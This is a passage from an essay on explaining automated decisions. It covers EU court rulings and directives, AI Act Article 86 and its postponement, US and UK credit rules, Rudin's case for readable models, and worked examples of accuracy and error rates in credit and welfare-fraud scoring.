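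The Court of Justice derived from this "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. The operator must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the operator from it.

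"Actually applied" may be the most important phrase in the judgment, because it rules out rationalisations. Some of the theories of fair procedure in the previous section could accept a plausible approximation, but the Court's wording leaves much less room for one. CK had been refused despite a good score, and the judges said that if the Vienna court confirmed that the actual profiling differed from the "equal weighting" result, the firm would have to explain the difference.

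The Court described what a sufficient explanation could look like, without adopting the expert's list or rejecting it item by item. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. In the loan example, the bank could state the level of credit use that would have led to approval.

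The suggestion doesn't quite fit the judges' reasoning. They based the right on people's need to contest decisions, but a counterfactual about credit use mainly helps the applicant with recourse. It doesn't show whether the bank should count credit use at all. CK has a right to an explanation but not to a justification, because the judgment doesn't oblige the credit agency to show that its factors predict unpaid bills.

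CK also did not obtain the right to verify the explanation herself. The Court pointed out that a different part of Article 15 lets people see their data and check them for errors. That would let her find a wrong address, but not a false account of what the firm did with the right one.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been secrecy, supported by an Austrian provision that excluded access, as a rule, where granting it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. An operator that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

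Before the judgment, an Austrian operator could invoke secrecy and wait for somebody to challenge it. Now the operator has to show the material to an outsider, who decides whether to order disclosure. This requirement is the closest the judgment comes to a check on faithfulness, because a court that has the formula can compare it with what the operator told the customer. But the procedure starts only when the operator pleads secrecy, so a clear, short and wrong explanation that doesn't mention trade secrets triggers no automatic review.

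### When somebody else makes the decision

The phone company refused CK, but a credit agency produced the score. Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only supplied a number and their clients made the decisions. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under the ruling, producing the score counts as an automated decision in itself if the client's choice to enter into, carry out or end a contract depends decisively on it, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry.

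Without the SCHUFA ruling, people might have been unable to get an explanation from either the agency or its client, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the formula and the client would have had no access to it.

The ruling also made it harder to avoid Article 22 through the older practice of placing an employee between the score and the decision. Lawyers already agreed that human review does not count if the reviewer lacks the training or authority to depart from the output. But according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, a common view held that Article 22 did not apply if the process ensured that a human examined each case, even if that human tended to follow the machine. Under the SCHUFA test, whether Article 22 applies depends on how heavily the final decision relies on the score.

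Monitoring fits this scheme less well. The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes analysing a person's work performance, reliability and behaviour, but the right to an explanation in Article 15 applies to decisions. A fraud flag that only refers a claimant's file to an investigator may not count as a decision. If the agency then stops the benefit mainly because of the flag, the SCHUFA reasoning seems to apply, though the Court has so far developed it for credit scores. National laws may also restrict access rights, for example to protect investigations, if the restriction is proportionate and respects the essence of the right.

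### Special rules for borrowers and platform workers

Two newer directives, which member states have to write into national law, avoid the argument over what "solely" automated means.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. The lender must then explain the assessment in terms the consumer can follow, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

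The directive also limits what lenders may consider. As Wendehorst and Dorffner summarise it, lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, or data from social networks. A borrower who learns that the lender used information outside these limits has a legal argument. Vredenburgh wanted institutions to provide a rule and a reason for it, and in this respect the directive comes closer than the GDPR.

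The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers delivery, ride-hailing and similar work, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose it. It defines an automated monitoring system as one that monitors, supervises or evaluates people's work by electronic means, or helps someone do so. It separately defines automated decision-making systems as those that make or support decisions that significantly affect workers, such as those about their assignments, earnings or accounts.

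Because the law defines monitoring systems separately from decision systems, the duty to inform workers begins with the monitoring. Platforms must tell workers that such a system is in use, which data and actions it tracks, including customers' ratings, and what the tracking is for. A courier can therefore learn that the platform counts rejected jobs without first being suspended. For decision systems, platforms must also disclose the main parameters and their relative importance.

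If the platform takes a decision, workers can ask for an explanation and a contact person to discuss it with. For the most serious measures, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the measure takes effect. Workers can request a review and must receive a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. These rules link explanation to control more closely than any other regime discussed here.

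### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it resembles product safety law, with duties for those who make and use AI systems. Article 86, which the European Parliament added late in the negotiations, is unusual in giving a right to the people affected. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, it was originally meant to cover decisions in which a human played a real part but still relied on an AI system's output.

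The right to an explanation, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that an operator bases on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. Annex III includes software for hiring, rating workers' performance and behaviour, detecting cheating in exams, granting or reclaiming public benefits, and scoring credit. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

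The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The SCHUFA judgment extended the GDPR's reach, so Article 86 has lost much of its purpose. Wendehorst and Dorffner think its main remaining contribution is the duty to explain the system's role in the decision. That could be valuable to someone whose refusal letter an official signed, because it would reveal whether the official did anything beyond signing it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc similarly describes the right as one that "lingers in the shadow" of its GDPR equivalent.

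Going by the wording of the law, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, which gives companies more time to prepare by postponing Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Everything else in the Act that had no date of its own became applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms.

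The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably has little practical effect so far. The same regulation amends Article 111, under which the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III applies in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts the operators of today's high-risk systems from the Act, including Article 86, until those systems are significantly redesigned after that date. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed. A court might still read the provisions more generously, to avoid leaving a right in force that nobody can use.

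The exemption could last long after 2027, since it has no general end date for private companies. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the regulation does not define what counts as a significant change. But public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The postponement means that the right to an explanation applies before a duty that supports it. Operators will not have to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, as Article 26(11) requires, until December 2027. Someone who doesn't know that software was involved has little reason to ask about its role. Wendehorst and Dorffner interpret the Act to mean that an operator should have to account for how it reached a decision if there are objective signs of such a system, for example because its use is common in the sector, but the text does not say this.

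Enforcement is weak as well. The Act sets a specific fine for failing to notify people, but leaves each member state to decide the penalty for failing to explain. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that this complaint is not designed as a remedy for individual rights. They see the largest gap in public administration. If an Austrian authority ignores a request for an explanation, the person has no decision to challenge in court, so Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend that Austria create a procedure for such cases.

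Consumer groups want the Commission to fill some of these gaps with guidelines. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks that explanations contain enough information for people to recognise a breach of the law, and that operators provide them without being asked. It also asks that operators who refuse to give an explanation state their reasons within a short deadline. Otherwise, BEUC warns, the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

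Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned certain forms of social scoring, which no explanation can make lawful. Wendehorst and Dorffner cite an example from the Commission's guidelines, in which a welfare authority estimates the likelihood of fraud partly from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from whether the claimant has an internet connection.

### A proposal to loosen Article 22

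In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Omnibus. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which operators may make them. The three existing grounds would remain, but an operator relying on a contract could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. A separate change would let operators refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data, which could lead to disputes over why somebody wants an explanation.

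None of this is law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a Council vote planned for 29 June 2026 did not take place because of disagreement about the content. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the expected agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, Article 22 applies as it stands, along with the Court's interpretation of Article 15.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

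For half a century, American credit law has required lenders to give refused applicants the reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute against discrimination, and applies whether software or a bank manager made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the statute, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and the reasons must be specific. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

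The official commentary on Regulation B describes how to pick the reasons from a credit score. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. For the refused loan, this gives the same result as the feature attribution in the first section, with late payments 12 points below average, income 3 and credit use 2. Another accepted method uses the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose that group averages an income of 32 thousand, one late payment and 45% credit use, which gives a score of exactly 40. The refused applicant is 8 points below this group on late payments, 1 point below on income and equal on credit use. Only a notice based on the first method could list credit use as a reason, although reducing it would bring approval whichever method the lender used.

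The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The notice therefore contains much less than CK can demand, but it reaches people who would never think to ask. Regulation B gives applicants no right to human review. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles them to a free copy and lets them dispute errors.

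The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with looser provisions, in force since February 2026. Operators can now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Stricter conditions apply only where the decision draws on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

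In return, the operator must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK has kept these safeguards but removed most of the restriction they used to accompany. The right to ask about the logic involved also remains. Because the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment came after Brexit, British courts may take it into account but need not follow it.

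| Regime | What triggers the duty | What the operator must explain | Who receives it | Power to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects, including a score on which another body's decision largely depends | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The affected person, on request | Human intervention and contestation under the contract and consent exceptions; authorising laws set their own safeguards |
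| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | The consumer, on request | Review by the lender |
| Platform Work Directive | Use of a monitoring system, or of a system that takes or supports decisions | What the platform tracks and why; main parameters; reasons for decisions | Workers, in advance and after a decision | Human review, with correction or compensation if the platform infringed rights |
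| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on output from a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request | None of its own beyond a complaint to an authority |
| US credit law | Refusal of credit or similar adverse action, automated or not | Specific principal reasons | The applicant, by notice or on request | Dispute of errors in a credit report; no general right to review |
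| UK rules since 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; the logic involved, on request | The affected person | Human intervention and contestation |

### Would XAI output satisfy the law?

An operator with an opaque model will probably turn to the methods described in the first section, but their output was not designed to meet legal requirements. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations from XAI methods for a credit decision, asked them to answer a questionnaire with the GDPR in mind, and held follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought that important information was missing. They were also concerned that the company supplying an explanation and the person receiving it have different interests.

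The study collected expert opinions in depth but did not measure how common they are. Still, its participants were better placed than most people refused a loan to understand a legal explanation. If they struggled, a chart of SHAP values is unlikely to be the concise and intelligible account that the Court of Justice requires. Better design could solve part of this problem by turning the chart into two sentences of plain language.

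Making an explanation accurate is harder than making it readable. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared XAI methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. Each area called for different properties, and current methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell furthest short in giving correct explanations and in estimating how far each explanation can be relied on. The Court asked for an explanation of what the operator actually applied, but the weights that LIME produces describe an approximation of the model.

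Counterfactuals are easier to verify. Anyone with access to the model can alter the applicant's details and see whether the result changes, so a court could check the claim in minutes. Their weakness is that several can be true at once, and the explainer chooses which to give. In the loan example, the bank could truthfully name lower credit use, higher income or a clean payment record as the change that would have brought approval. If both late payments belong to another customer, only mentioning the payment record would prompt the applicant to look for the mistake, and the judgment leaves the bank considerable freedom to mention one of the others.

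## The case for readable models or proven performance instead

Some critics of after-the-fact explanations think operators should replace opaque models with models that people can read. Others would keep the opaque models, without explanations, as long as somebody has tested them thoroughly.

### Why a separate explanation goes wrong

The best-known case for readable models is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It begins by arguing that if an explanation matched an opaque model completely, the operator could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that cannot replace the model must therefore differ from it for some people. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and the people who receive explanations cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

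An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal record, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear model fits a curved relationship badly, and including race can reduce the error because race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data. COMPAS may therefore not depend on race except through those correlations.

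Credit customers face a milder version of the problem. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a customer who is both praised for using little credit and warned about having fewer than five accounts. This makes it hard for the customer to know whether to open another account.

Rudin concludes more from the logical point than it supports. An explanation that is wrong for some applicants may still be right for a particular one, and a counterfactual explanation can be exactly right because it claims so little. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the most useful one depends on the person. One applicant may find it easier to save money than to get a better-paid job, another may not, and the bank rarely knows which option is easier for a given applicant.

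### Does readability cost accuracy?

In its call for proposals, DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, and illustrated this with a chart. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Her experience is with tabular data, where each column means something, such as income or the number of late payments. She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on such data if it is prepared properly.

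Her main example is a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences
- of any age, with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, again including Rudin, tested lists of this kind on the records of 6,907 defendants (*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, 2017). The lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Neither figure is impressive, since always predicting "no arrest" would have been right 54% of the time.

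The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm found it by searching for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005 for these lists, so an extra rule had to correct mistakes about at least 0.5% of the people in the training data, or roughly 31 out of 6,217. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm can skip most of them by proving that they cannot be the best. According to Rudin, it finds the best list for these data in under a minute.

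A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

The credit example comes from a 2018 competition in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Chen and colleagues submitted a readable model instead and won an award. The data covered about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit, about half of whom later fell seriously behind on their payments. The model sorts 23 inputs into ten groups, such as those about missed payments. It scores the applicant on each group, converts each score into a probability of default, and combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum to produce the final estimate.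 Chen and colleagues also constrained certain inputs to move the estimated risk in only one direction, so that a longer credit history, for example, never raises it.

They compared it with other models, each trained once on the original inputs and once on inputs cut into ranges (such as a risk score below 64, or below 71). The table includes XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

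| Model | Accuracy with inputs cut into ranges | Accuracy with original inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model of Chen and colleagues | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Best neural network on ranges | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The readable model's lead over XGBoost and the best neural network is too small to count as a difference, because accuracy varied by about two points between test runs. Cutting the inputs into ranges made more difference than switching from logistic regression to a neural network. Rudin reports the same pattern from a project that predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while a model the team could read helped them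 find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

Rudin argues that readable models do so well because limited data usually fit many different models almost equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, contrast this with a mathematical argument by Dziugaite and colleagues that the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall, because readable models are a subset of all models. This is true of the best models that exist, but training has to find a good one from limited data, and a flexible model can easily mistake accidents in the data for patterns. Simple models are less prone to this error, though their advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows.

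The comparisons in recidivism and credit both come from teams that specialise in readable models. They used at most about 10,000 people and opaque models from 2021 or earlier, so they do not settle how a readable model would fare against today's best methods or on a bank's millions of records. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, a later paper on Rudin's side, concedes part of this. It calls the superiority of opaque models a myth, but accepts that neural networks and boosted trees are more expressive than traditional linear models when training data are plentiful. Anyone who claims that a particular opaque model is worth its opacity should have to show the gain, and Rudin proposes requiring operators to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes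 decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well.

### The limits of readable models

Readable models are hardest to build for images and text, since a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. For example, a model labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of a typical one. These classifiers were almost as accurate as ordinary neural networks. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, so a person looking at the two heads can only guess what it has matched. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions, but doubt that such models can replace opaque ones for images or text.

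A model made of readable rules can also grow too large to read in full. Rudin discusses a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse an applicant. The lender could show each refused applicant just one rule that applied to them, for example "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". This explanation would be short and true, but if two other rules also applied, the applicant could fix everything it listed and be refused again. An auditor would still have to read every rule.

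A readable formula may rely on an input that readers can't inspect. One of the 23 inputs in Chen and colleagues' credit model is an "external risk estimate", which itself summarizes other risk markers. Anyone can see how many points the estimate adds, but not how it was derived.

Making a model readable does not make it fair either. Angelino and colleagues let their algorithm use race in some runs, and none of the best lists included it. Even so, both the lists and COMPAS had higher true and false positive rates for Black defendants, meaning they flagged a larger share both of those who went on to reoffend and of those who did not. The lists count prior offences, which partly reflect where police make arrests. A defence lawyer can at least see that the lists do this and argue about it, which is a real advantage over COMPAS.

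A readable model also does not establish what is true of a person, since another trained on nearly the same data may make a different prediction. Angelino and colleagues trained their lists ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Seven runs produced lists much like the one above, while the other three added a rule that predicts an arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two priors therefore depends on which tenth of the data was left out. Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage because experts can choose the one that makes most sense, but the 24-year-old might see it as a reason to contest the result.

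*No silver bullet* adds that no rigorous definition of an interpretable model exists, and argues that even these models need explaining. A later section covers the empirical question of whether people decide better with readable models. Babic and Cohen would make readable models the default and require evidence before an operator may use an opaque one, but they oppose a general ban on opaque models because it could hold back useful technology. In criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept some loss of accuracy, perhaps a large one, to know the actual reasons for a decision.

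Sometimes an opaque model only needs to be published. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its owner released it. It is opaque because it is secret, and the company has little reason to replace a product it sells with three rules that anyone can copy.

### Trust without understanding

Critics who put testing first question whether trust in a model requires some understanding of it, as Rudin and the builders of XAI methods both assume. Their favourite counterexample is medicine. Babic and colleagues point out that people have relied on paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Drawing on the philosopher Alex London, they argue that such trust rests mainly on institutions. Companies must test a drug in trials, a regulator examines the results, and the public believes that the regulator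 cares about patients' safety.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors have a duty to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate opaque model in favour of a readable one may be harming its patients. Maya Krishnan's point that auditors can detect bias from outcomes alone extends this reasoning from accuracy to discrimination.

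Understanding a rule is not enough to make people trust it either. Babic and colleagues imagine a rule for allocating organs that is simple, public and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less.

Scott Robbins would require an explanation of the decision, not of the doctor or algorithm that makes it. Against those who want algorithms explained, he argues that people can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could write the rules themselves and would not need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know the right considerations without knowing how much weight to give each. For example, a law school might agree to judge applicants only by their grades and a test score but still need data to find the best weights.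 This reply also helps Rudin's case, because a model that only sets the weights on two agreed inputs is easy to read.

The drug comparison has a weakness in welfare or credit. A patient who takes an approved drug wants the same thing as the doctor who prescribes it, and can usually stop if it does not work. A claimant under investigation for fraud has not chosen to be monitored and gains nothing directly from it. Many systems that judge people have also never had the kind of independent review before use and harm reporting afterwards that drugs have. A testing-first policy would need institutions to do both, as well as a good accuracy figure.

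### A double standard for machines?

Employers reject candidates on instinct, and loan officers cannot trace the mental process that led them to refuse a loan. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) asked whether people who demand transparency from algorithms hold them to a higher standard than they hold humans. Huang and Grote note the worry that such a double standard would distort how institutions are designed. An agency might, for example, keep a slow and biased committee because nobody requires its members to explain how their brains produce decisions.

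The complaint that AI is held to a stricter standard than people has some force against the demand to trace every computation, but less against the demand for specific reasons, since institutions often require those from people too. American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit, whether a bank manager or a scoring model made the decision.

Babic and Cohen give the strongest reason for treating human decision-makers and models differently. People often do not know why they acted as they did, so a law that required judges to report their true motives would demand the impossible. (The section on rationalisation discusses how unreliable such reports are.) A readable model's formula, by contrast, is the reason for its output. If operators can easily supply the actual reasons, the fact that people often cannot is a poor excuse for withholding them. This argument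 does not support demands for explanations of opaque models, whose actual reasons are as hard to recover as a judge's.

It is also reasonable to inspect a scoring model more closely than any single loan officer, because a flaw in the model affects every applicant. A prejudiced officer affects only the applicants that officer handles, and a colleague may decide differently.

### Justification instead of explanation

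An appeal judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what really motivated the decision. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to software. As Babic and Cohen summarise her view, a bank with an opaque model may give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income or a short work history, even if that reason didn't produce the refusal.

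Babic and Cohen reject this. They imagine a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences out of prejudice and always cites their lack of remorse. Remorse may be a legitimate consideration, and each sentence looks acceptable by itself, but the judge never applies that reason to white defendants. Reasons that did not produce the decision also mislead people who plan around them. In their other example, one pilot follows another. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but says it was to let the follower catch up, the follower will misjudge what the leader will do in the next cloud. Hadfield's bank would be offering rationalisations, which the Court of Justice has since ruled out in the EU.

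Three years later Babic and Cohen, now with Julian Savulescu, defended justification themselves. This is compatible with their earlier position, which objected to a substitute reason that passes for the real one. A justification in their later sense does not describe what happened inside the model. It only has to show that the model's way of distributing benefits and harms is ethically acceptable. They hold that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

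Suppose that during a flu outbreak a hospital uses a model to treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but not if the model misses illness in Black patients, because then the hospital is not treating the sickest first. Deciding whether the policy is justified requires comparing outcomes and making a moral judgement, not knowing how the model weighs its inputs. Babic and colleagues do not want to leave that judgement to a machine.

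This is a better test of a policy than any feature attribution, but it is less useful to a patient whom the hospital has turned away. "We treat the sickest first" justifies the refusal only if the hospital measured this patient's illness correctly, and the patient can't dispute that without knowing what the hospital measured.

### What a good record means for one claimant

To see how far proven performance can go, suppose a welfare agency monitors 100,000 claimants for fraud, and 1% of them commit it. Its monitoring system catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

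| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The monitor classifies 94,950 people correctly, or 95% of them. But only 900 of the 5,850 flagged claimants, about 15%, have committed fraud. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them produces more flags than the fraudsters do. For half the flags to be correct, the agency would have to cut that 5% to about 0.9%.

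"95% accurate" is also a poor measure here, because a monitor that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. It is more useful to compare the share of true cases among the flagged, 15%, with the share among the rest, about 0.1%. That difference is a good reason to look at the flagged files first, but it is far too weak to justify stopping anybody's payments. A defender of testing can accept all this, since the agency learns through testing that 85% of its flags are wrong.

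Testing cannot establish whether a model is right about a particular case. Huang and Grote distinguish reliability, which concerns a model's track record, from contestation, which concerns an individual decision. A flagged claimant who hears that such flags are right 15% of the time cannot tell from this whether her flag is one of the correct ones or what would clear her name.

The agency might not learn this from an explanation either. Suppose the monitor flags people whose reported income differs from their employer's records. That explanation could be faithful for all 5,850 flags, both the 900 correct ones and the 4,950 wrong ones. An honest claimant can still learn from it which document to bring.

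### When the record stops holding

Huang and Grote say that a test result is a good forecast of a model's performance only if the test data are plentiful and the people in them resemble the people the model is used on. If the agency used its monitor in a region where only 0.2% of claimants commit fraud, it would get 180 correct flags and 4,990 wrong ones for every 100,000 claimants, even if both error rates stayed the same. The share of flagged people who are guilty would fall from 15% to 3.5%.

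Error rates can also change. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did very well in its first tests but much worse on images from elsewhere. According to *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, it had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk anyway. Both camps can cite this case. Rudin, who says the model relied on the word "portable" on the images, thinks a readable model, or even an explanation of the opaque one, would have exposed the fault, while advocates of proven performance can point out that another test, on different patients, did expose it.

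A harder problem arises when the model predicts the wrong thing accurately. Huang and Grote mention a system that used people's healthcare costs to estimate their need for care. If some patients receive less care than they need, their costs are low, and a model that predicts those costs perfectly will rank them as healthy. Testing the model against costs will not reveal the error. The tests of the rule lists and COMPAS have a similar weakness, since they compared predictions with new charges, and plenty of crime never leads to a charge.

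The welfare agency has a similar problem, because it knows who committed fraud only where somebody has investigated. If it investigates only flagged files, the 100 fraudsters whom the monitor missed never appear in its records, and the monitor would seem to catch all fraud. To estimate the true figure, the agency has to investigate some unflagged claimants at random. But only about one in 940 of them is a fraudster, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one on average. Anyone told that a monitor "catches 90%" has reason to ask how the operator found the other 10%.

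Huang and Grote report the view that explanations are best used as a sanity check, and that operators have more efficient tools for finding such faults, such as cleaning the data better and detecting when a new case looks unlike anything in the training data. Explanations are least useful for revealing a badly chosen target. A faithful explanation of the healthcare model would list past illnesses and treatments, which look like sensible signs of need, and a reader would have to ask separately what the model was predicting. A readable model has the same limitation, because its formula shows how the inputs produce the score but not whether the score measures the right thing.

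An average error rate can also hide faults. Suppose 10,000 of the agency's honest claimants have irregular incomes, and the monitor wrongly flags 20% of them but only 3.3% of the other 89,000. The overall rate of wrong flags is still 5%. Testing people with irregular incomes separately will reveal the problem at once. But an auditor who does not think to do this may learn of it only from the claimants, who can report a pattern only if the agency tells them why the monitor flagged them.

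## The difference between an explanation and control

A claimant who reports a pattern of wrong flags still cannot make the agency act on it. Similarly, the refused loan applicant may know exactly how the bank arrived at her score of 31, but the bank can leave the decision, the formula and her payment record unchanged. To get any of them changed, she needs an appeals office, an employee with authority to override the score, a court or a new law.

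Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that people who can see a system can also govern it. One limit of transparency they describe is that it burdens individuals, who must find and interpret the information and work out what matters, and may then discover that they can't change anything. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives people only the illusion of a remedy, and they would prefer a right to better decisions.

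People who complain about an algorithm often want the result removed and care little about how it was produced. Mario Costeja González went to court because a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper notice about a debt he had long since paid. He asked for the link to be removed but never asked Google to explain its ranking. The EU's Court of Justice decided in his favour in 2014.

An explanation is only one step on the way from a bad decision to a corrected one. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which the process can fail:

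- The applicant does not know why the bank refused.
- She knows the reason but has no evidence with which to test it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- An appeals office exists but has no criteria for deciding.
- The office agrees with her, and nobody corrects the record.

An applicant may learn from an explanation that she has too many late payments, but she still needs to see which payments the bank means and then find someone who will listen.

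### Who holds the control

An affected person has control over a decision if they can appeal and somebody must act on a successful appeal, or if they can refuse to be judged by software. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside the audits and risk rules that American proposals tend to favour. They classify existing schemes for contesting decisions by whether they set exact steps or only a general standard, such as a fair hearing, and by whether they cover only procedure or also specify grounds on which the person is entitled to win.

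The US Fair Credit Billing Act gives cardholders a good deal of control over a disputed charge with almost no explanation of how it arose. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing can withhold that amount while the card issuer investigates, for at most 90 days. The cardholder doesn't need to know how the charge arose, because "I never bought this" is enough to start the process.

An applicant refused by a bank can't say what it got wrong until she knows what it counted, so an explanation helps her appeal a great deal. It helps less with a right to refuse automated assessment. Someone deciding whether to refuse mainly needs to know that software will assess them and how often it gets people like them wrong.

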